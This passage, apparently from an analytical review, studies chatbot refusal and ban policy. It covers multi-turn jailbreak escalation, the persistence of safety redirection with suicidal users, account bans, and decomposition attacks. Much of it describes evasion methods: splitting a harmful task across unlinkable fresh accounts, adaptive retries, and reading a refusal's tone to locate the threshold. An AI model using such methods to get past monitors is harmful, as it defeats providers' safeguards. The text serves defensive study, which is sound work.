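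The averages hide large differences between models, and for these prompts the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of defence. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts even with no defence in place. On the other two, SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 and lowered it from 56% to 49% for Granite 4.1, though that fall could be due to chance. Pratap and colleagues did not adapt the prompts to the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

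### Fairness and explanations

Any random rule can treat identical people differently. Braverman and Garg note that this may be illegal in some settings, where applicants with the same features must get the same result. Eeckhout and colleagues' crackdown has the same problem, because it singles out people who are no more likely to offend than anyone else. If a chatbot refused at random, two nurses could send it the same question about a sedative and only one might get an answer.

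Geary and Gouk reply that fixed rules are unfair too, because a decision-maker who expects people to game a rule tends to make it stricter, which shuts out suitable applicants who can't or won't game it. A random rule can help these applicants if it gives people less reason to game it. Braverman and Garg's examples offer some support for this. When two equally qualified groups differ in how easily they can raise their scores, a single fixed rule can be less accurate for the minority, and the right amount of noise can remove that gap in accuracy.

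These replies are weaker when users can retry without penalty. Fresh randomisation then favours whoever retries most, and a program will retry more times than a nurse on a night shift. Persistent randomisation removes that advantage, but a nurse with an unlucky draw is refused for a month, however good her reasons.

Refusals are also hard to explain. Explaining a fixed rule helps both honest users and attackers, while hiding it leaves both guessing. A provider can publish a randomised rule in full, as Geary and Gouk's learner does, but it can give a user refused at random no reason except bad luck. It could let that user appeal to a member of staff, but the appeal would only give the user another attempt unless staff can tell a nurse from someone pretending to be one.

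## Escalation within one conversation

The retry formula assumes that each attempt is independent of earlier ones. But within one conversation, the chatbot reads its own earlier replies along with each new message, so a reply can affect what happens several turns later. A mild answer may give a malicious user something to build on, and an early refusal may make another refusal more likely.

Game theorists draw this kind of conversation as a tree. Each point where a player chooses is a node, and each option is a branch to the next node. On each of its turns, the provider can answer, refuse or redirect (decline but offer related help). The user then stops or sends another message. Every path through the tree ends in a payoff for each player.

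### Working backwards from the last turn

Backward induction solves a game tree by starting with the last decision and working out what the player there would do. It then treats that outcome as settled and repeats the step for the decision before it, until it reaches the first.

Suppose 1,000 people ask the question about the sedative, and 10 of them are malicious. As before, refusing an honest user loses 1, and helping a malicious user does harm of 1,000. A redirection, such as general safety advice and the number of a poisons helpline, does no harm by itself. It keeps about a fifth of the benefit to honest users, roughly in line with the satisfaction ratings Zheng and colleagues collected. In a single exchange, redirecting loses 792 and refusing loses 990, so the provider should redirect.

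If the conversation continues after a redirection, a malicious user can ask a follow-up question that looks harmless next to the advice the chatbot has just given. Suppose the model should refuse these follow-ups but answers 5% of them by mistake. The malicious user decides last. If an answer is worth 100 to him and asking takes effort worth 1, he will ask, because a 5% chance of an answer has an expected value of 5. All ten malicious users therefore follow up, and the expected harm is 10 × 0.05 × 1,000, or 500. The provider has to count that 500 against redirection when it decides whether to redirect.

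| First reply | Loss from the first exchange | Expected loss from follow-ups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Refusal | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Redirection | 792 | 500 | 1,292 |

The redirection itself does no harm, but it is still a worse choice than refusing. It would be better only if the chatbot wrongly answered fewer than about 2% of the follow-ups.

The table assumes that a refusal ends the conversation. If the malicious users also follow up after refusals, and the model wrongly answers 4% of those follow-ups, the total for refusing rises to 1,390 and redirecting is better again. The better choice depends on how much more often the model makes mistakes after a redirection than after a refusal. A provider could measure this by sending the model the same follow-ups in both cases.

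### Han and Zhu's game tree

Han and Zhu model jailbreaking as a tree of this kind. The two players, an attacker and a defender, both see the whole conversation so far, *h*. The defender can accept, reject or redirect each message. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1, while a blocked or safe conversation gives both 0.

The defender is the leader. In each round it chooses the reply *a* that maximises:

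v₂(*h*, *a*, BR(*a*))

Here BR(*a*) is the attacker's best follow-up to that reply, and v₂ is the rest of the game's value to the defender. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, both players choose optimally after every history, including histories that sensible players would never reach. This rules out plans that a player would abandon when the time came to carry them out.

Han and Zhu illustrate the need to look ahead with the example of a defender that redirects a hostile request, then accepts a follow-up that exploits the redirection. However, backward induction with their payoffs gives no reason to avoid redirecting, because the defender can reject the follow-up and get 0, the same payoff as rejecting the first request. Redirecting is dangerous only for a defender that will make mistakes later, like the 5% in the sedative example, and an equilibrium of this game contains no such mistakes.

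The payoffs are a bigger problem, because they make refusing everything optimal. They also assign no benefit to redirection, so the model can't be used to decide when a redirection is worth the risk. And since the game is zero-sum, a leader that commits in advance does no better than one that plays well at every turn, so the gains from commitment in the nurse and lending examples can't arise here.

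The game also has perfect information, so the defender knows that it is facing an attacker. A real provider would have to estimate q, the share of malicious senders, and update the estimate after each turn as users stop or persist. It might then answer a follow-up that comes mostly from honest users, even though an attacker could send it too.

### Safe replies next to unsafe ones

Nobody can draw the full tree, because the next message could be almost any text. Han and Zhu therefore look at variations close to the current conversation. Let v be 1 if the conversation has produced a jailbreak and 0 if it hasn't, and let v̄ be the average success rate of nearby variations. The conversation is in a local equilibrium if:

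v̄ ≤ v + ε

The tolerance ε is meant to be small, so that changing the message gains the attacker little on average. Han and Zhu distinguish three regimes:

- **Defender error:** v is 1. The inequality always holds, but only because the attacker has already succeeded.
- **Fragile safety:** v is 0 but v̄ is high. The chatbot refused this message but would have answered many similar ones.
- **Local equilibrium:** v is 0 and v̄ is low. The chatbot refused this message and would refuse most of its neighbours.

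If 12 of 20 rewordings of a refused message would succeed, v̄ is 0.6 and the refusal is fragile. A test that sends only the original message would miss that fragility. But a low average doesn't mean a persistent attacker would fail. If only one of the 20 would succeed, v̄ is 0.05 and the conversation could count as a local equilibrium, yet an attacker who tried all 20 would find the one that works. The condition is therefore weaker than an ordinary equilibrium.

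Han and Zhu built a defence from this idea, called the Purple Agent because it combines the roles of attacker (red, in security jargon) and defender (blue). After a safe or redirected reply, it simulates possible follow-ups and remembers any that would have succeeded. It also remembers actual jailbreaks, and it blocks new messages that closely resemble anything in its memory. The table gives the average number of jailbreaks over five runs when the stronger of two automated attackers had 100 attempts:

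| Model | Without the defence | With the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.4 | 17.7 | 62% |
| Qwen-Plus | 31.0 | 18.0 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 23.4 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.8 | 27.2 | 20% |

On DeepSeek-V3, the reduction was 71% with 50 attempts but 50% with 200, so the defence may weaken as the attacker keeps trying. An attacker who needed only one answer would usually have got it from any of these models.

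Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocked messages that the defence is precise and leaves ordinary use largely unaffected. But they didn't test it on messages from benign users, so they have no estimate of over-refusal. Their automated attackers also abandon any message that the model rejects and continue from another one, whereas many real users reword the rejected message.

### Does continued pressure wear a model down?

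*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested how models respond to an attacker over many rounds. The attacker, a language model trained for the purpose, targeted Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It pursued five forbidden goals with each target, one per conversation, for a total of 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Three AI judges scored every reply from 1 (flat refusal) to 5 (full help), and an attack succeeded if at least two judges gave a reply a 4 or 5.

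Three attacks succeeded in the first round, and a fourth succeeded in the second, after a refusal. In the other 11 conversations, the scores varied at first but settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten. The models seemed to become firmer under pressure.

This is very little evidence. Only 12 conversations continued past the first round, and one of those attacks succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate after the first round runs from 0.2% to 38%. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but couldn't afford them. The attacker was also unreliable. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single messages, and in longer trial runs it gradually drifted from its goal and began thanking the target for its insights. In three rounds of the main experiment, it produced refusals instead of attacks. The target models might have failed more often against an attacker that could use the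 later rounds properly.

Larger studies disagree about when attacks succeed. In *PsychJail* (2026), which used 543 requests per model, the average successful attack took 1.20 to 1.37 turns, but the attacker had been trained with a reward for succeeding early. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that more turns lead to more successes. However, it grouped its requests by how many turns a successful attack had needed, so the groups may have differed in more than length. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five attacks on 159 forbidden behaviours and found that their ranking depended heavily on the judge and on how many turns and retries each attack could use.

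The length of a conversation seems to matter less than whether the attacker adapts. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025) tested whether models would follow custom rules of behaviour, in single messages, in simple longer conversations and in conversations planned by an adaptive AI attacker. The table gives the share of behaviours for which a model clearly broke its rules:

| Model | Single message | Simple conversation | Adaptive attacker |
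|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |

Extra turns alone made a clear difference only for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column somewhat overstates the effect of adapting, because the attacker tried five strategies for each behaviour and needed only one to work. But even if the five attempts were independent, GPT-4o's 25.1% would mean that each strategy succeeded 5.6% of the time, far more often than the simple conversations did.

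An earlier refusal may also make a model more likely to refuse again. *Benchmarking Factual Robustness of LLMs via Multi-conversation Persuasion* (2026) calls this "refusal inertia". In its test of persuasion on factual matters, a DeepSeek model that started every attempt with no memory of the others gave way within eight attempts for 96% of 50 subjects. This result is consistent with refusal inertia but doesn't establish it, since eight independent attempts, each with a one-in-three chance of success, would also produce at least one success about 96% of the time. The WildChat story requests are better evidence, because the same users' retries succeeded about four times as often in new conversations as in existing ones.

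Providers try to train models to make better use of the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training the model to notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% where the risk was suicide or self-harm, and by 16% where it was harm to others. The post gives no starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unknown. Anthropic reports that its Sonnet 5 model tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did. This amounts to looking ahead in the game tree, and it may mean the provider doesn't have to recognise a harmless-looking final step.

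### When users decline a chatbot's advice

A chatbot's behaviour can also change when nobody is attacking it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, such as a crisis line, a clinician or a trusted person, the user declined, typically by saying they would rather keep talking to the chatbot. Once the chatbot dropped the recommendation or the user had declined ten times, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

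Across all the chatbots, the first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations, but the chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user declined. Nepal and colleagues define persistence as the number of times the user could decline before the chatbot stopped recommending outside help. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average, 9.94, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, 0.01. Eight of the chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, while 27.4% of all conversations still contained a recommendation after the tenth.

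The table gives results for seven of the chatbots:

| Chatbot | Still recommended help after ten refusals | Recommended it again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 82.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7% | 78.7% | 97.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 97.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 34.0% | 98.4% |
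| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76.0% | 100% |

The simulated user only said no, as many distressed people would, without disguising a request or inventing a purpose. This ordinary insistence changed what most of the 17 chatbots did, but a test of only their first replies would have rated them all almost equally.

Nepal and colleagues leave open how persistent a chatbot should be, and more persistence isn't necessarily better. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its recommendation to seek help but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the recommendation almost at once, but it asked about safety in every reply to a refusal and usually recommended help again later. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from doing so.

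The sooner a chatbot stopped recommending outside help, the more often it presented itself as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). This pattern may be harmful, because a user who has turned down other help and gained a willing listener may have less reason to contact anyone else.

In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot was less persistent, and in the two OpenAI pairs average persistence fell by about half. Nepal and colleagues couldn't establish why. The severity of the user's first message mattered less than the choice of chatbot. Average persistence was 3.0 refusals when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 when they expressed an intention to act.

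This user sent the same ten lines in the same order, whereas real people would explain themselves or change their minds. Nepal and colleagues also reached the models through a programming interface, without the standing instructions that a consumer app may add. Anthropic found that such instructions on claude.ai improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. Users of the apps may therefore see different results.

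### Repeating a refusal word for word

A chatbot that holds firm can still handle the conversation badly. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, describe "refusal looping", in which a chatbot repeats the same refusal while the user keeps raising new points. They conclude that the conversation then stalls and the user escalates or leaves.

Their evidence for this is limited because a language model played all the users. They generated 2,980 conversations with five chatbots, and in half of these they instructed the simulated user to become more confrontational in stages. Because the escalation was partly scripted, the experiment can't show that repeated refusals caused it. It is better evidence that escalation worsens the chatbot's responses. With the scripted escalation, the share of GPT-4o's conversations with at least one breakdown rose from 64% to 77%,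 though "breakdown" is a broad label that also covers shallow sympathy and contradictory advice.

Real users sometimes respond in the two ways Deng and colleagues describe. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that students soon learned to predict certain refusals and their rough wording. When ChatGPT told one student that it had no personal experiences to draw on for an interview question, the student asked for advice on answering it instead and got a usable reply. Another student insulted the chatbot and left. These refusals were about ChatGPT's abilities rather than its safety rules. In Kireyev's data, which cover refusals of riskier requests, a refusal often made users less likely to send another message, but the analysis did not separate the effect of repeated wording from that of the refusal itself. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that repetition might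 matter because people may see an occasional refusal as caution but a series of refusals as incompetence.

A provider can word each refusal differently without changing its decision. Suppose the nurse asks for the dangerous dose three times. The first refusal could explain the concern, the second could respond to what she has added and suggest the hospital pharmacist, and the third could briefly tell her that further rewording won't help. This would save her time if it were true. If the model complies on the fourth attempt, she and any attacker who tries the same thing will learn to ignore such statements.

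Varied wording can also accidentally reveal how close a request is to the refusal threshold. If the chatbot sounds more apologetic near the threshold, a probing user can use its tone as a guide. The wording should therefore depend on what the user has said, not on how close the classifier came to allowing the request. Random variation would also avoid revealing this, but an honest user might mistake a softer phrase for a change of mind and keep trying.

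A consistent chatbot should still change its decision when it learns something relevant. If the nurse's hospital has verified her through a system the provider trusts, her third request deserves a different decision from her first, but not if she has only repeated herself more firmly. Deng and colleagues also observed the opposite failure, in which a chatbot told a user that something was no great matter and two turns later demanded that they take full responsibility for it, although nothing had happened to justify the change.

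One recommendation is that chatbots follow a refusal with an attempt to repair the conversation, such as by acknowledging the user's view or suggesting a constructive next step. Suggesting a next step is a form of redirection. It helps honest users immediately but, as in the sedative example, may give a malicious user a better starting point for the next message.

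## Bans, account histories and the cost of a new identity

A ban takes away a user's account and whatever they expected to do with it later, while a refusal wastes only a few seconds. The threat of a ban can therefore deter attempts that the refusal policy might fail to stop.

Let p be the chance that an attempt gets a forbidden answer, g the value of that answer to the user, d the chance that the provider detects the attempt and bans the account, and L the user's loss from a ban. The expected gain from an attempt is pg and the expected loss is dL, so the threat deters the user if:

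pg < dL

If p is 0.02 and g is 100, the expected gain is 2. If d is 0.1, the loss from a ban must be more than 20 for the expected loss to exceed that gain.

L is the smaller of what the account is still worth to the user and what it costs to replace. Someone who uses a chatbot for work every day might value an account at several hundred, but if an equally good one costs 5, they lose only 5 when they are banned. The expected loss per attempt is then 0.5 and the expected gain is 2, so the ban deters nobody who values the answer at 100. An attacker who kept trying until he succeeded would need 50 attempts on average and would lose about five accounts, so he would spend about 25 on replacements to get an answer worth 100 to him.

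With L at 5, the provider could still deter him by detecting more than 40% of attempts or by cutting p below 0.5%. Either change would probably require stricter classifiers, which also catch more honest users. A ban does not deter someone who wants only one answer and gets it before being banned.

### Cheap pseudonyms

New identities are easy to get on most of the internet. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled how this affects cooperation among strangers. Each round, people in a large group are paired at random, and each person can behave well or cheat. If both behave well, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Everyone can see the record attached to a name. After each round, some people leave and newcomers replace them.

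Good behaviour is stable if people have to keep their names, because others cheat a known cheat in the next round. If people can change names freely, a cheat can drop the bad record and return as a newcomer, so good behaviour survives only if newcomers do worse than people with good records. In one such arrangement, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers behave well while veterans cheat them just often enough to make starting again not worthwhile. When a tenth of the group leaves each round, the arrangement lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95.

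They prove that in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than always distrusting newcomers. A gentler rule is to distrust newcomers only after a round in which a veteran misbehaved. But in a large group, some veteran makes a mistake in nearly every round, so newcomers are still distrusted almost all the time.

A chatbot provider can ban people itself, so it doesn't need its users to punish each other. But a ban still takes almost nothing away unless an old account in good standing is worth more than a new one. The provider could apply a stricter refusal policy to every account for its first month. A banned attacker would then lose a month of fuller access as well as the 5.

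These dues are more wasteful than the ones in the model, where veterans gain half of what newcomers lose. When a chatbot refuses a nurse because her account is new, nobody gains. Friedman and Resnick similarly find that slow starts, in which newcomers can do only low-stakes things at first, are less efficient than dues that somebody else receives. An attacker could also open accounts months ahead and let them age.

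An entry fee avoids the waste, since somebody receives the money, but it is hard to set one that deters rich cheats without excluding poor honest people. In Friedman and Resnick's example, people stay for ten rounds on average, so honest participation is worth 10 to them, and the rich care a hundredth as much about money as the poor. Cheating once gains 1, so a fee must be at least 100 to deter a rich cheat, which is more than any poor person would pay for something worth 10.

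For a chatbot, much depends on whether honest users can recover what they put in. Suppose a provider has a million users, of whom 1,000 are attackers making ten attempts a month each. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the attackers get 200 forbidden answers a month, and if each answer does harm of 1,000, the monthly harm is 200,000. The provider also wrongly bans 0.1% of its honest users each month, or 999 people.

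Suppose the company adds paperwork that raises the burden of opening an account from 5 to 21. This deters the attackers but adds about 16,000 to the losses of the wrongly banned users, who have to do the paperwork again. If 100,000 honest people join every month, the paperwork also adds 1.6 million to their combined burden each month, eight times the harm it prevents.

A refundable deposit of 16 would be much better. Honest users would get it back when they closed their accounts, except for the 999 who were wrongly banned. Friedman and Resnick mention such bonds but note that many people on the internet would distrust the central authority needed to decide who forfeits the money. A chatbot provider already acts as that authority when it decides whom to ban. A deposit would also deter someone who plans to leave after one answer, as long as the provider detects him before returning it. It would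 still exclude people who can't spare the money and give the provider a financial reason to ban users.

### Bans and appeals in practice

Anthropic publishes a count of its bans every six months. The table draws on its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025 and 2026). The appeal figures for late 2025 come from a blog post that quotes the company's figures, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

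| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while overturned bans rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become better at correcting them.

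The number of honest users Anthropic wrongly banned in the first half of 2026 is very uncertain. If all of them appealed and won, there were about 42,000. If the people who appealed were typical of everyone banned, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much nearer the lower figure, because someone running a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each. But some honest people will have opened another account or gone to a competitor instead of appealing.

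An appeal is also cheap talk if the reviewer has only the user's word to go on. It is more informative when the reviewer can read the account's history, but outside reviewers usually can't. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and social media platforms, reports in its *Transparency Report* (2026) that in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, the platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed to review the decision.

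OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives no total for banned accounts. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company's European suspension figures include warnings, so they don't show how many accounts it banned.

User reports suggest what an honest person can lose. In November 2026, many people complained online that OpenAI had closed their accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes unverified reports from subscribers paying $200 a month, some of whom could no longer reach their saved chats. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), from a Chinese AI news outlet, found that most complaints came from people who had shared accounts or resold access, though a few said they had done neither. OpenAI had not commented publicly on the closures at the time.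 The article also mentions that OpenAI had earlier banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

A provider can reduce these losses without weakening the deterrent much. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, users on its individual plans can still log in to export their data after it bans them for breaking the usage policy. Old chats are probably worth more to an honest user than to an attacker with a week-old account.

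### People who come back

Neither company's figures show how many people return after a ban, but individual cases show that some do. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a person who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the company had a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts. But OpenAI discovered the killer's second account only after the killer's name became public, as WTOP's *OpenAI says Canada mass shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) also reported. O'Leary promised better detection of repeat violators but did not explain how the second account went undetected or what the killer used it for.

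Organised groups return too. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes new bans for a Russian influence operation that the company had exposed a year earlier. The group had also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that some organised groups use different models for different stages of their work. This also limits L, since a user who can get the same help from a competitor loses at most the trouble of switching.

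The largest known networks of replacement accounts belong to companies that resell access to Claude where Anthropic doesn't offer it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, rival AI developers used these services to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it, and one network ran more than 20,000 at a time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of fraudulent accounts* gives totals of over 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. The case shows that accounts can be easy enough to replace that resellers treat them as disposable, but it is weak evidence about people seeking one dangerous answer, because these developers wanted ordinary answers in bulk.

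Providers have tried to make extra accounts harder to get. According to its help pages, OpenAI uses phone verification and blocks internet phone numbers. 机器之心 reports that in early November 2026 the company began limiting how many paid accounts could use the same device or payment card. OpenAI also says that when it bans someone, it may close that person's other accounts, so anyone who keeps spares has more to lose. These measures all depend on linking accounts to the same person, and a mistake can punish a relative or flatmate who shares the device.

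### Harmful tasks spread over several requests

The deterrence condition assumes that the provider can recognise an attempt. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used chatbots at each stage of recruitment. Their requests for help with a cover letter or an interview question look like any other job applicant's. If the provider detected only one attempt in 1,000, the loss from a ban would have to exceed 2,000 to deter an attempt, given the earlier values of p and g.

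Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how much this kind of splitting helps an attacker. They assumed the attacker has a weak model without safeguards, which will answer anything but lacks the necessary knowledge, and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks the task into smaller questions, sends them to the strong model and combines the answers. The benchmark measures uplift, meaning how much better the attacker does this way than with the weak model alone.

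Uplift is hard to measure with questions that a weak model can already answer or that a strong model doesn't refuse. Brown and colleagues therefore generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that several strong models without strict safeguards answered identically, a safety-trained model refused, and weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions survived, along with some on cybersecurity. The table gives the share of the biology questions each model answered correctly, with at most 12 calls to the strong model per question:

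| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting made the most difference with GPT-5, which resisted ordinary jailbreaks best. It answered 48% of the smaller questions but only about 1% of the originals. But the questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were guesses, and answering them is much easier than carrying out an attack. The answer key also relied on agreement between models.

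A defence that judges each request separately can't detect a harmful combination of innocent requests. A stateful defence stores earlier requests and judges each new one together with them. Brown and colleagues found such defences promising, but assumed that each user keeps one stable account. If an attacker opened a new account for each request, each account's history would contain only one innocent request.

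### The limits of memory without linkage

Sun, Zhao and colleagues studied what a provider can do in that situation in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026). They call the requests a provider can attribute to the same user a linkable group. One attacker may control many such groups and combine the answers on his own computer, where the provider can't see this.

Three accounts that each ask for a different piece of a harmful program might belong to three strangers or to one attacker, and other people often want each piece for honest reasons. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, it must treat the accounts identically, however good its software is. Sun and colleagues therefore imagine a provider that has a perfect memory, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of what each request supplies, and lacks only the knowledge of who will combine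 the answers.

They first consider an attacker who tries once for each piece. To be certain of stopping a task, the provider has to block one piece for everyone who asks for it. It does least damage by choosing the piece that the fewest honest users want. Let D be the number of honest requests for that piece, added up over all the protected tasks, and let B be the number of honest requests the provider is willing to block on average. The lowest attack success rate it can achieve is:

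1 − B/D

Attacks succeed with probability 1 − B/D (or zero, if B is larger than D), where B is the number of honest requests the provider will block on average and D is the number it would block by always refusing the rarest piece of each protected task. Suppose the provider protects two tasks, and the rarest piece of one has 10 honest requests and the rarest piece of the other has 30, so D is 40. If B is 10, the provider can do no better than to block both pieces a quarter of the time, and attacks succeed 75% of the time. It should make one random draw for both tasks, because with separate draws an attacker who pursued both would complete at least one 94% of the time.

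This result assumes that honest and malicious users are equally likely to arrive through new accounts. If honest users mostly return to accounts the provider knows, while attackers use new ones, the provider can block the first request from each new account with little harm to honest users. This policy resembles Friedman and Resnick's dues and likewise works badly for a service with many honest newcomers. In Sun and colleagues' data, a provider had to block about 0.8% of the matching honest requests to stop every one-attempt attack if honest users had stable accounts, and 17.5% if they all used new ones.

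### What retries add

Sun and colleagues then let everybody, honest or not, try up to R times for each piece. The lowest achievable attack success rate becomes:

1 − b/(d(R − (R − 1)b))

Here b is the share of honest requests, including retries, that the provider blocks. The symbol d, which earlier meant the chance of detection, now means the share of honest users' needs that are for the rarest piece of a task, summed over all tasks. Each need counts once, however often the user retries.

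If d is 0.25 and the provider blocks 1% of honest requests, attacks succeed at least 96% of the time when R is 1 and 99.2% when R is 5. The success rate approaches 100% as R grows. To withhold a piece from someone who tries five times, the provider has to refuse five times, and each honest user who wants the same piece is also refused five times. The provider can therefore withhold the piece from fewer people under the same limit on the share of requests it refuses.

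Part of this increase comes from how the formula counts the harm to honest users. When R is 5, blocking 1% of requests leaves only about 0.2% of their needs unmet. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts each blocked workflow once, where a workflow is one honest user's need and any retries. If f is the share of workflows that end with no answer, the lowest attack success rate is 1 − f/d, which doesn't depend on R. With f at 1%, it is 96%. Counting workflows seems fairer, since each user wanted only one answer, but a provider would hardly consider a 96% attack success rate safe.

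Retries help an attacker more if he learns from refusals and can start afresh each time. Suppose a task needs four pieces, and his best approach to each has a 50% chance of success on every try. He completes the task 6% of the time with one try per piece, 88% with five, and 99.6% with ten. To prevent this, the provider must make at least one piece completely unavailable, including to honest users. The provider can't learn from its own decisions in the same way, because a blocked request doesn't reveal whether the sender was honest.

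### Experiments with unlinkable accounts

To test real defences, Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks that need 365 pieces in all. Software checked that each piece worked. They also collected 11,393 matched benign requests, which ask for the same pieces for harmless purposes, and 1.5 million unrelated ordinary requests. They considered a defence acceptable if it blocked at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the ordinary ones.

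The table shows some of the results when the attacker had one attempt per piece:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| AI judge with a running summary of related requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Comparison with a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% |
| Exact knowledge of every piece, one record for all users | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knowledge of who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

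The judge was the best of the realistic defences that stayed within both limits, but it stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. A defence with perfect knowledge of the requests stopped every attack but blocked more than a fifth of the matched benign requests. When that defence instead kept a separate record for each linkable group, attackers with fresh accounts always succeeded. The last row is an ideal that no provider can reach from its own records.

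Some defences did well when the attacker followed a fixed plan. In one set of tests, the list of known pieces stopped every first attempt while staying within the limits, but 98.9% of attacks succeeded after a single retry.

Sun and colleagues also tested a standard learning algorithm whose only feedback was whether the provider allowed or blocked each of its requests. Its median success rate over 3,072 simulated conditions was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach. An attacker who knew the true chances of success from the start did only slightly better, at 99.8%.

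These results come from synthetic tasks and software-generated benign requests. They show that such attacks can defeat a stateful defence, but not how often anyone attempts them. They also assume that the provider can't link the attacker's accounts, which is sometimes too pessimistic. With the resold Claude accounts, Anthropic noticed variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, but someone who needs four answers would leave a much fainter pattern.

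The attacker in these tests also pays nothing for a new identity. Sun and colleagues list payment and rate limits among the possible remedies, along with better linkage, scoped authorisation and control over how people can use the answers. Charging for each account helps even when the provider detects nothing. If a task worth 100 needs four pieces, each from a new account, the attacker would spend 20 at a price of 5 per account. At any price above 25, the accounts would cost more than the task is worth, unless the attacker could reuse them for other tasks.

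### The privacy cost of linkage

A provider doesn't know in advance which accounts it will need to link, so it has to keep records on everybody. Its staff may read flagged conversations, and governments can ask for the data. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. These numbers are small for a service with more than a billion users, but one account can hold years of conversations about health worries and family quarrels.

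After the Tumbler Ridge killings, Canadian ministers asked OpenAI why it hadn't alerted the police when it banned the account. O'Leary replied that the account had not met the company's threshold for a referral at the time but would under its revised rules. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argued in the column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for more openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police. Honest users may also stop asking about violence or suicide if they think a stranger will read the conversation. Counts of wrongful refusals or bans would miss these users.

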